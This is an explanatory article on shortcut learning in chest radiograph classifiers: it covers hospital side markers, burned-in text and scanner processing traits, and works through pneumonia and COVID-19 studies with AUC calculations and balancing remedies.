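# Removing hospital tokens and text markers from chest radiograph classifiers

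## Markers, text and scanner traits on a chest radiograph

A chest radiograph classifier is a program that takes an X-ray image of the chest and returns a score for a disease such as pneumonia, COVID-19 or a collapsed lung. Developers build one by training a neural network on thousands of radiographs already labelled with a diagnosis. In these images, a metal "L" or "R" marks the side of the body, the words "AP PORTABLE" may appear in a corner, and the grey levels and the look of edges vary with the machine that took the image. If the sick patients in the training set come mostly from one hospital, any trace of that hospital predicts the diagnosis, and the network can perform well by recognising the hospital.

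A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. One example is the hospital token, a side marker whose shape, lettering or position is particular to one hospital. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which classifiers could rely on such tokens to decide whether a radiograph showed pneumonia, a fracture or COVID-19. A radiograph also picks up many other traces of its origin between the exposure and the training file, and erasing the token does not remove them.

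### From exposure to training file

In the standard posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector, and the beam enters through the back. Patients who cannot stand usually get the anteroposterior (AP) view, in which the beam enters from the front, often from a portable machine at the bedside.

The heart looks larger on these bedside images. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives three reasons: the heart is near the front of the chest and so further from the detector, the X-ray tube is closer, and sick patients often cannot take or hold a full breath. In intensive care the tube is often 40 inches away instead of the ideal 72, according to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*. The shoulder blades appear outside the lungs on a PA image but over the upper lungs on an AP one. In *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and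 colleagues (2019) warn that a model trained on too few AP examples may mistake the larger heart shadow for heart disease.

Equipment tends to change with the view. In *Serum LDH*, a study of children with COVID-19, the hospital took AP images with a Shimadzu mobile unit at 100 cm and PA images with Philips equipment at 180 cm. A network trained on such images has at least three ways to detect that somebody judged the patient unfit for the standard view.

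Laterality markers are letters that show which side of the body is which. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Barry, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes the gold standard as a lead marker that the radiographer places in the field of view before the exposure. Digital radiography also lets staff add the letter on the screen afterwards. In *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*, Chung, Kumar and colleagues (2020) checked 421 radiographs at a children's hospital in Adelaide and found 86 with a lead marker, 323 with a digital one and eight with both. None of the 56 portable images met the best-practice standard of a correct lead marker. The audit covered all body parts at one hospital, so its percentages may not hold for adult chest imaging. Still, the type of marker in this audit gave some information about where the exposure took place, and so perhaps about how ill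 the patient was.

The machine then processes the raw signal before anyone sees it. Most manufacturers use multi-frequency processing, which adjusts coarse structures and fine detail separately, and departments rarely change the default settings, according to *Contemporary research in digital radiography*. Image texture therefore varies by manufacturer, and sometimes by individual machine. In *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, two scanners of the same GE model at one Cambridge hospital trust had different settings because the radiologists using them had chosen differently.

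Many machines also write text into the pixels. This burned-in text can give the orientation, the patient's position, the time and sometimes the patient's name. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, explain that the machine adds it before sending the image to the hospital archive, so nobody can recover the pixels underneath. They had to remove names and dates before publishing their images, so their software searched for text and painted a black box over anything that looked like private information, while keeping text with radiological meaning.

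That cleaning left behind the black box itself and some of the original text. Human reviewers looked more closely at some of the remaining phrases, including "MICU", a location inside the hospital, and "prt rr slot 11", a note on technique. MICU usually stands for medical intensive care unit, so it can indicate that a patient is gravely ill.

Hospitals store radiographs in a format called DICOM, which keeps the pixels together with separate data fields for details such as the view and the equipment. Researchers could in principle use those fields to balance their training data, but the fields are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, looked for the view in one commonly used field and found it in only 56.5% of 22,274 images. In 2.9% of those, relying on the field would have meant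 labelling a side view as a frontal one.

Export adds the last layer, and every collection does it in its own way:

- Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, shrank images of typically 3000 × 2000 pixels to 1024 × 1024 bitmaps and set the brightness range from the DICOM defaults.
- Bustos and colleagues also used the DICOM brightness settings, where available, but kept the full resolution.
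- Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, stretched each image to 256 grey levels, applied histogram equalisation, which makes all grey levels about equally frequent, and saved the result with lossy JPEG compression.

Counting grey levels might therefore be enough to tell some collections apart. Researchers usually process the files again before training on them. Luo and colleagues, for instance, gave every image the same average brightness and spread, then resized it to 512 × 512 pixels for their standard classifier. This evens out overall exposure but does not remove a letter, a black box or a manufacturer's edge sharpening.

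### The public collections

Much of the research on these shortcuts uses six public collections. Four are large and general. The other two date from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when *BIMCV COVID-19+* (de la Iglesia Vayá, Saborit and colleagues, 2020) released images from Spanish patients and other researchers gathered COVID-19 radiographs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The sizes given for these two are those that *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports for its own experiments.

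| Collection | Where the images come from | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland; an extension of ChestX-ray8 | 112,120 frontal images, 30,805 patients |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | about 224,300 images, 65,240 patients |
| MIMIC-CXR | Emergency department patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 images, 65,379 patients |
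| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | about 160,900 images, 67,000 patients |
| BIMCV-COVID-19+ | Several hospitals in the Valencia region, Spain | 1,596 images, 1,015 patients |
| GitHub-COVID | Figures in scientific papers and assorted websites | 408 images, 262 patients |

Each of the four large collections comes from a single institution, so in a mixed training set, identifying the collection also identifies the hospital. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network to name the collection from the pixels alone, a task known as source identification. They used only PA images so that the network could not rely on differences in view. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, but the network was almost never wrong, with an overall F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1, explained below)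 of 0.993. They left text and markers in the images, so the experiment cannot show which trait the network relied on.

### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

The procedure of DeGrave and colleagues is typical. They started from a network that had already learned to sort everyday photographs and gave it a new output layer, which returns a number *p* between 0 and 1 for each disease. A loss function measures how far *p* is from the true label *y*, which is 1 for disease and 0 for none:

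loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For a diseased patient, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. After every batch of 16 images, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. The team ran through the training images 30 times and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. They kept all images of each patient on the same side of the split between training and testing.

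The loss formula doesn't refer to lungs, so a weight that responds to a metal letter can lower the loss just as one that responds to fluid in the lung can. The letter is probably the easier pattern to find because it is bright and has a fixed shape.

The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.6, and five healthy images score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes ten pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. The diseased image scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUC is 9/10, or 0.90.

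The F1 score also depends on a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same classifier flags three images, two of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are diseased, is 2/3. Its recall, the share of diseased images that it flags, is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.80. If a new scanner raises all seven scores above 0.5 without changing their order, the AUC stays at 0.90, but precision drops to 2/7 and F1 to 0.44.

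The source of the test images matters even more than the choice of measure. An internal test uses unseen images from the training sources, while an external test uses images from sources absent from training. The generalisation gap is internal performance minus external performance. Luo and colleagues trained a standard classifier that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.93 in the internal test, but 0.51 and 0.55 on two external sets, which is barely better than guessing. The gap was therefore about 0.4.

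Rafferty and Rajan found similar drops across seven network designs. One of their networks, trained on ChestX-ray14, had an AUC of 0.914 and an F1 of 0.758 on that dataset, averaged over six labels. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC fell to 0.664 and the F1 to 0.286. With the original cut-offs, it flagged nearly every MIMIC-CXR image, diseased or not.

A gap between internal and external scores doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut, since patients and labelling also differ between hospitals. The network may also be using a shortcut when the gap is small, because some shortcuts carry over, as DeGrave and colleagues note. For example, a network can recognise the AP view at a new hospital too, and if sicker patients there also get AP images, its external score will be misleadingly high.

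### When a trait becomes a harmful shortcut

A marker, text or scanner trait can harm a classifier only if the model can detect it and it predicts the label in training but not in use. For example, a token that appears on every training image is easy to detect but doesn't predict the label. A trait that perfectly matches the disease may still do no harm if resizing removes it, because the model can't detect it.

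A classifier can score well above chance using only the hospital token. In a hypothetical dataset, hospital A contributes 1,000 images, 400 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 1,000 images, 50 of them with pneumonia. A classifier that uses only the token gives every image from A a score of 1 and every image from B a score of 0. Its AUC over the pooled images is 0.75, counting ties as half a win. Within either hospital, every image gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. In the worst case of confounding, where all the pneumonia images come from A and all the healthy images from B, the token alone would give an AUC of 1.0.

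The first condition is much easier to check than the second, and researchers sometimes treat it as sufficient. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cautions that finding scanner or hospital information in a network's internal features does not show that its diagnoses depend on that information. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, likewise found that how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as age is a poor measure of how much it uses that attribute. To show use, researchers have to change the trait and observe the output, as in the marker swap test, which exchanges markers between two images.

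Treatment devices can also predict the label without being the disease. A chest drain, for example, is a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and public collections contain many images taken after its insertion. Unlike a token, the drain is there because of the disease. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CheXpert and varied the share of drains among the pneumothorax test images. The AUC was 0.77 when none of these images had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.85 when all did.

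On NIH images, which the classifiers had never seen, the AUC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without, so the advantage persisted at another hospital. This would be expected if doctors at both hospitals treat the condition the same way. The comparison does not separate the effect of the drain from other differences between treated and untreated patients, but it raises a practical concern because the classifiers do worse on patients whose collapsed lung has not yet been treated. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a similar problem with heart monitor cables, which can serve as a cue for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue.

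Tokens and devices call for different handling because a token can be erased without losing medical information, while erasing a drain means repainting part of the chest, possibly over the lung being assessed. The AP view falls between the two because its use depends on both the hospital's habits and the patient's condition.

Researchers have tried several fixes for marks and for acquisition traits, meaning any image property that comes from equipment, positioning, processing or file handling. Masking covers markers and text with a blank patch, and inpainting fills the patch with plausible pixels. In lung segmentation, a model outlines the lungs so that developers can delete everything outside them. Harmonisation processes images from different scanners until their brightness, contrast and texture match. Domain-adversarial training leaves the image unchanged and trains the classifier so that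 a second network cannot use its internal features to identify the image's source. Multi-hospital training adds images from many sources, in the hope that no single hospital's traits will correlate with the disease.

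## Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

Much of the concern about hospital shortcuts goes back to one experiment on pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks at two hospital systems and tested them at a third. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether networks for reading radiological images still worked at outside hospitals. Their material was 158,323 frontal chest radiographs:

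| Hospital system | Radiographs | Mean age | With pneumonia | Type of patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) | Not reported |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) | Mostly inpatients, on portable machines |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) | Outpatients |

Zech and colleagues attribute the very high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai to sicker patients and looser labels. Most of the patients there were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. To label the images, the team read 405 Mount Sinai radiology reports by hand and trained a text program to label the rest. This program counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist only raised it as a possibility. On 122 test reports, it found 34 of the 41 that were positive for pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81 (Zech, Badgeley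 and colleagues, 2018, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, the preprint of the study). The NIH labels came from a different program with hand-written rules, and the Indiana labels came from people who read the reports.

The network was DenseNet-121, a standard design with about seven million weights that had already learned to sort everyday photographs. The team shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels. At the NIH and Mount Sinai, they assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing, and they kept all the Indiana images for the external test. One network learned from NIH images, one from Mount Sinai images and one from both. Their AUCs for pneumonia were:

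| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled internal test and 0.815 at Indiana, a generalisation gap of 0.116. The internal figure is strange, because the same network reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when each set was tested separately. Those scores are about the same as those of the networks trained at each hospital alone, so the jointly trained network had an advantage only in the pooled test.

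### Ranking patients by hospital alone

After outside reviewers commented on the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model for comparison. It ignores the image and gives each patient a score equal to the pneumonia rate in their hospital's training data. Its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861.

A hand calculation comes close to that number. The Mount Sinai test set has 8,388 images. At 34.2%, about 2,869 of them show pneumonia and 5,519 don't. The NIH test set has 22,062 images, and at 1.2% about 265 show pneumonia and 21,797 don't. The trivial model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, which amounts to calling all Mount Sinai images positive:

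- true positive rate = 2,869 / (2,869 + 265) = 0.915
- false positive rate = 5,519 / (5,519 + 21,797) = 0.202
- AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2 = 0.857

The last formula follows from the definition of the AUC, which compares each patient with pneumonia to each patient without. In 73.05% of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 25.24%, both come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half a correct ranking. The sum is 0.7305 + 0.2524/2, or 0.857 again.

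The small difference from 0.861 is probably because the 34.2% describes the whole Mount Sinai collection. The accuracy figures for the test set imply a rate of about 35.7%, with which the formula gives 0.860.

Pairs that span the two hospitals also explain the overall AUC of 0.931. They make up three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test, and to reach that AUC the joint network must have ranked about 98% of them correctly, compared with 80% of the pairs within Mount Sinai and 73% of those within the NIH. Some of this difference may reflect real disease, because a very ill inpatient and a fairly healthy outpatient are easier to tell apart than two inpatients. But a network that recognises the hospital would also produce this pattern.

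Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, extended the calculation to any number of sources. Let *P* and *N* be the total numbers of positive and negative cases, and *Pⱼ* and *Nⱼ* the numbers from source *j*. Then

AUC from source alone = [Σ *PⱼNₖ* over pairs where *j* has the higher disease rate + ½ Σ *PⱼNₖ* over pairs with equal rates] / (*P* × *N*)

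The second sum includes each source paired with itself. The result was 0.697 for five collections of speech recordings. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting this kind of result from a model's AUC, so the 0.07 difference between 0.861 and 0.931 does not measure how much the pneumonia network learned from the lungs.

In simulations for *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), pooling two datasets inflated the AUC when the dataset with higher scores also had more cancers, but deflated it when that dataset had fewer.

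One way to avoid the problem is to measure the AUC within each hospital and then average. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends this for multicentre medical studies, weighting each centre by its share of the cases. For the joint pneumonia network that gives 0.915 × 0.805 + 0.085 × 0.733, or about 0.80, close to the 0.815 at Indiana. The gap of 0.116 therefore comes mostly from an inflated internal score. The joint network did better at Indiana than either single-hospital network, though the confidence intervals overlap.

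### How a network can tell the hospitals apart

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to test whether the hospital could be identified from the pixels. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%).

They then examined which parts of the image indicated where it came from. DenseNet-121 reduces a radiograph to a 7 × 7 grid of features and normally bases its prediction on the average of all 49 cells. The team instead applied the final weights to each cell separately. This gave each region its own probability that the image came from the NIH, and the team displayed these probabilities as a heatmap.

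On individual images, the heatmaps highlighted the metal hospital token near the corner, which on its own made the hospital system trivial to identify. But the network had plenty of other evidence. Across 100 NIH radiographs, it could identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty from each of 35.7 of the 49 image regions on average. The count ranged from 21 to all 49.

Removing tokens was therefore unlikely to be enough. A token covers perhaps one or two regions, and if a developer erases it, dozens of other regions still reveal the hospital. Zech and colleagues suspected that this was because hospitals took, processed and compressed their images differently. Those differences affect every pixel, including the pixels over the lungs, where a developer can't paint them out without damaging the image.

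The count of 35.7 has a weakness, though, because the cells are not independent. Each cell draws on a wider area of the radiograph than its own square, as a member of the team explains in the blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, so a token in the corner can influence cells some distance away. Later experiments that cut away the surroundings test the point more directly.

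Heatmaps of this kind also provide no independent check on whether the network's answer is right. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that for networks such as DenseNet-121, the map is just the final score spread over the image, so it shows only where the evidence is.

The pneumonia heatmaps in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* suggest that the network used more than the lungs. In one NIH patient, the signs of pneumonia were mainly in the lower right lung. The network placed the image in the top 2.5% for pneumonia risk, but the bottom edge of the image raised the score most, and two of the most suspicious areas of the lung lowered it. In another patient, the word "PORTABLE" and the side markers raised the score. Both images came from the same collection, but even within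 one collection, a marker can reveal which machine took the image.

### Two departments with different machines

Zech and colleagues tested this within a single hospital, Mount Sinai. They trained a network on its portable radiographs to tell whether each came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The network correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set.

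The team only found out why when they looked through the images themselves. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air looked white, and these images also had distinctive text that marked the side of the body and showed that a portable scanner had been used.

Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so the department predicted the disease, but it would have been a weak shortcut. Applying the earlier formula to these test images gives a department-only AUC of about 0.51, because the two rates are fairly close and 93% of the images come from the wards. The risk is greater if a hospital uses one machine for intensive care and another for outpatients, since the disease rates may differ many times over.

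Training and testing at one hospital does not avoid the problem. Recognising the X-ray machine would improve the network's score on an internal test, and nobody would notice the flaw until a department bought a new machine.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The evidence so far that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia is circumstantial, because the three hospitals also differ in patient age, severity and labelling. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and men and women had it equally often. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

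In the preprint, Zech and colleagues report internal tests on about 3,900 images from each cohort, presumably with the same skew as the training images. The values in the hospital-only column below come from applying the earlier formula to the intended rates.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
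| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The balanced network performed about equally well in both tests. As the skew grew in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The gap between the two scores reached 0.258 in the most skewed Mount Sinai cohort. A developer who looked only at internal scores would have chosen the network that did worst at the new hospital.

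It isn't obvious why the Indiana score falls. Every Indiana image comes from the same source, so a pure hospital signal would shift all the predictions equally and leave their order unchanged. Two explanations seem likely. The network may learn less about the fainter signs of pneumonia because it can lower its loss by recognising the hospital. Indiana images may also vary in how closely they resemble Mount Sinai's, in which case the shortcut would add noise to the ranking.

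This experiment is stronger evidence than the heatmaps because the team changed the link between hospital and disease and observed the result. It does not show whether the network used the token, the text or differences in image processing.

### How much 39 cases can support

The Indiana figures are much less certain than the internal ones because they rest on only 39 patients with pneumonia. If one of them dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would fall by 1/39, or about 0.026. The intervals for the balanced and most skewed networks overlap. The reported significance tests compare each cohort's internal score with its own Indiana score or with the balanced internal score, but they don't compare one Indiana score with another. The steady fall on both sides of the balanced cohort suggests a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

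The networks trained only at the NIH or only at Mount Sinai showed no significant drop in performance at Indiana (P = 0.58 and 0.27), but with so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

The joint network was also less useful than its AUC suggests. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off on each test set so that the network would catch at least 95% of cases, as a screening programme might require. At Indiana it caught 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases but flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 patients without pneumonia, so only 1.3% of the patients it flagged had the disease.

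The label "pneumonia" also meant different things at different hospitals, which explains part of the gap in prevalence between 34.2% and 1.2%. A network that learns to identify the hospital is therefore partly learning which definition applies. The engineered cohorts equalise prevalence, but their labels still follow different definitions.

Better labels in an outside test set can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH images and tested it at two outside sources. Over eight shared findings, the average AUC was 0.857 at the NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. Over ten findings, it was 0.829 at the NIH and 0.893 in Hanoi. They think it rose in Hanoi because five radiologists had agreed on each label there, whereas the NIH labels were extracted automatically from reports.

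### Balancing as a fix

The engineered experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to balance the training images so that the disease is equally common in every source. Knowing the hospital then doesn't help predict the disease, and the hospital-only AUC is 0.5. Balancing doesn't change the tokens, text or processing in the images. A network could presumably still identify the source, but training would do little to reinforce this.

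Balancing clearly has a drawback, because it discards training data. Suppose a developer wanted to balance the full NIH and Mount Sinai collections and keep every pneumonia image. The NIH has 1,353 of them, so matching Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2% would leave room for only about 2,600 NIH images without pneumonia. The developer would have to discard the other 108,000, or 98%. In the pneumonia study, the balanced network scored 0.732 at Indiana, while the joint network, which was trained on far more images without balancing, scored 0.815. However, the intervals overlap and the two networks differ in other ways.

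Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*, avoided that trade-off by keeping the training set size fixed. They mixed ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert into 11 training sets, each with 1,099 pneumonia images and 1,099 others. Across the sets, the share of pneumonia images from ChestX-ray14 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, while its share of the other images fell from 100% to 0%. The networks trained on the 0% and 100% sets were almost always right on test images divided between the datasets in the same way, and almost always wrong when the division was reversed. On an evenly mixed test they did no better than guessing, because they had learned to detect the hospital instead of pneumonia.

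The network trained on balanced data did best on the evenly mixed test, but its accuracy was only 63.89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Heatmaps showed networks responding to printed text even at a 60/40 split, so a mild imbalance may be enough to cause this. On the easier task of detecting any abnormality, balanced training reached 73.01% accuracy and imbalance did less harm.

The difficulty of the task mattered in another experiment too. In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel combined pneumonia images of children from Guangzhou with images of adults from the NIH. With balanced training, the AUC on a balanced test set was 0.99 for the children and 0.77 for the adults. When 95% of the pneumonia images came from one collection and 95% of the healthy images from the other, the AUC barely changed for the children but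 fell to between 0.68 and 0.70 for the adults. Age and source changed together, so the network may have used either. But networks seem to rely on a shortcut most when the disease is hard to see, as pneumonia is in adults.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of balancing in *When More is Less*. Using four large public collections and nine labels, they compared training on images from one hospital with training on images from two. They split the test images into diseased and healthy at each hospital and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, even though the test included images from that hospital.

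Balancing helped in 45 of those 47 settings, but the balanced pair beat training at one hospital in only 33 of the 45. Balancing hurt in 26 of the 61 settings where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discarded images. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set constant, the share of settings where a balanced pair did worse than a single hospital fell from 27% to 16%, so lost data explains a good part of the failures but not all.

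Compton and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the rest. Balancing makes hospital and disease independent across the whole training set, but the two can stay linked among images that the network represents similarly if the image reveals the hospital imperfectly. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, the label for which the network's features predicted the hospital least well (93% against 99%).

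Developers can also keep all the images and weight them differently in training. Polak and colleagues tried both discarding and weighting on speech recordings. For one type of speech feature, discarding recordings until every collection had the same rate of depression cut the gap between pooled and held-out testing from 0.206 to 0.023. Discarding the same number at random, with the rates unchanged, left the gap at 0.209, so the improvement came from balancing the rates and not from the smaller dataset. Weighting only reduced the gap to 0.194, although it worked better for a second type of feature. They used discarding to show the mechanism and do not recommend it in practice.

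A newer approach is to correct the scores after training. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) tested this on collapsed lung detection, where chest drains can act as a shortcut. They adjusted the scores separately for images with and without a drain, as though the disease were equally common in both groups. The AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on test images where the drain pointed to the wrong answer, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 where it pointed to the right one. The test used only 100 images, but the results suggest that the network had also learned real signs of disease.

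This correction, if applied to hospitals, would convert a score of 0.342 from Mount Sinai and a score of 0.012 from the NIH to the same number, because each score equals the local base rate. It requires knowing which hospital an image came from and having labelled images from that hospital, so a hospital absent from training would have to supply some.

All three methods also need both diseased and healthy images from every source. In the worst case of confounding, where each source has only one kind, no selection of images can balance the sources, and computing the weights would require dividing by zero.

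## COVID-19 detection trained on mixed public collections

Zech and colleagues had patients with and without pneumonia from every hospital in their study, but developers of COVID-19 classifiers in early 2020 had no comparable data. Most relied on GitHub-COVID for images of the disease. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) counted only 144 frontal radiographs in that collection. For images without the disease, developers used pre-pandemic collections, which contained more than 100,000 radiographs.

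As a result, nearly all the positive images came from one source and nearly all the negative images from another, which is worst-case confounding. One version of COVIDx, a popular mixture, had 421 COVID-19 images from four small sources. A fifth source supplied all 8,851 normal images and all but 28 of the 6,040 images of other pneumonias. By the formula in the previous section, a classifier based only on whether an image came from the fifth source would have an AUC of 0.999. In the pneumonia study, the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

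Confounding this strong also removes the errors that might train a network to stop using the shortcut, because relying on the source causes no mistakes if every image from it is positive. A pneumonia network that relied only on the hospital, by contrast, would give high scores to thousands of Mount Sinai patients without pneumonia, and each mistake would raise its loss.

Maguolo and Nanni list early results that looked excellent, including an accuracy of 98% for a network by Narin and colleagues. Its 50 COVID-19 images came from GitHub-COVID and its 50 healthy ones from a collection on Kaggle, a data science website. The Kaggle images show children, whereas the average age in GitHub-COVID was 57 in the version that DeGrave and colleagues used. The network could have scored 98% by telling children from adults. Castiglioni and colleagues avoided the problem of recognisable collections by gathering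 their own images, including 250 with COVID-19 and 250 without for training, and obtained an AUC of 0.80.

*COVID-Net* is a network trained on COVIDx. Its developers cropped the top 8% of every image to reduce embedded text. This would not remove a marker beside the shoulder or the difference in contrast between two collections.

### Naming the collection with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested how well a network could perform with the lungs almost entirely hidden. They took images from GitHub-COVID, ChestX-ray8, CheXpert and the children's collection on Kaggle, scaled the shorter side of each to 360 pixels, and covered the centre with a black square. The largest square, 300 pixels wide, left a 30-pixel border on a square radiograph, or about 31% of its area.

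They then trained AlexNet, an older and fairly simple network, to identify which collection each image came from. Because GitHub-COVID was small, they divided it into 11 parts and trained 11 times, holding out a different part for testing each time. As far as the records allowed, they put all images from the same doctor into the same part, so that the network could not succeed by learning to recognize one hospital's machine.

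The AUCs for telling each pair of collections apart were:

| Pair of collections | 300-pixel square | 240-pixel square, contrast and shape evened out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| ChestX-ray8 and children's | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CheXpert and children's | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| GitHub-COVID and ChestX-ray8 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| GitHub-COVID and CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.957 |
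| GitHub-COVID and children's | 0.993 | 0.974 |

For comparison, they cite an AUC of 0.76 for a well-known network that detected pneumonia from whole images. They also tried to remove two obvious clues: they equalised the contrast, because CheXpert images looked unusually stark, and cropped the images to similar proportions. The AUCs barely fell, as the right-hand column shows.

The network correctly classified only 88 of the 144 GitHub-COVID images with the largest square and 59 after the contrast step. The AUCs stayed high because it rarely mistook an image from another collection for one from GitHub-COVID.

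Maguolo and Nanni note that these results are a minimum, since the square also hid any source traits in the middle of the image. The experiment shows that an AUC above 0.9 on such a mixture is weak evidence of detecting the disease, though it doesn't prove that a COVID-19 classifier trained on whole radiographs relies on the border. Maguolo and Nanni recommend that anyone who reports a result on GitHub-COVID also report, as a baseline, how well a network can identify the source.

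### How a score can fall below chance

In their second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni kept the black square but trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 images from all others. Each time, they left one of the three large collections out of training and tested on that collection plus held-out GitHub-COVID images. The AUC was 0.68 when they left out ChestX-ray8, 0.62 for CheXpert and 0.36 for the children's images.

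An AUC of 0.36 is worse than guessing. In 64% of pairs, the network gave the child a higher COVID-19 score than the patient from GitHub-COVID. A network that had learned nothing would be wrong in about half the pairs, so this one had learned a rule that worked in training but tended to rank the new images in the wrong order.

Maguolo and Nanni think the network learned its rule from the negative images. ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert each have a distinctive look, while GitHub-COVID has none because doctors from all over the world contributed to it. The network could therefore do well by scoring an image as negative if it resembled either of the two large collections and as positive otherwise. The children's images resemble those two collections even less than the GitHub-COVID images do, so they got the highest COVID-19 scores.

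Suppose a network's score measures only how much an image differs from the negative training images, and that three COVID-19 images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 while three children's images score 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7. The COVID-19 image scores higher in two of the nine pairs, 0.9 against 0.8 and 0.9 against 0.7, so the AUC is 2/9, or about 0.22.

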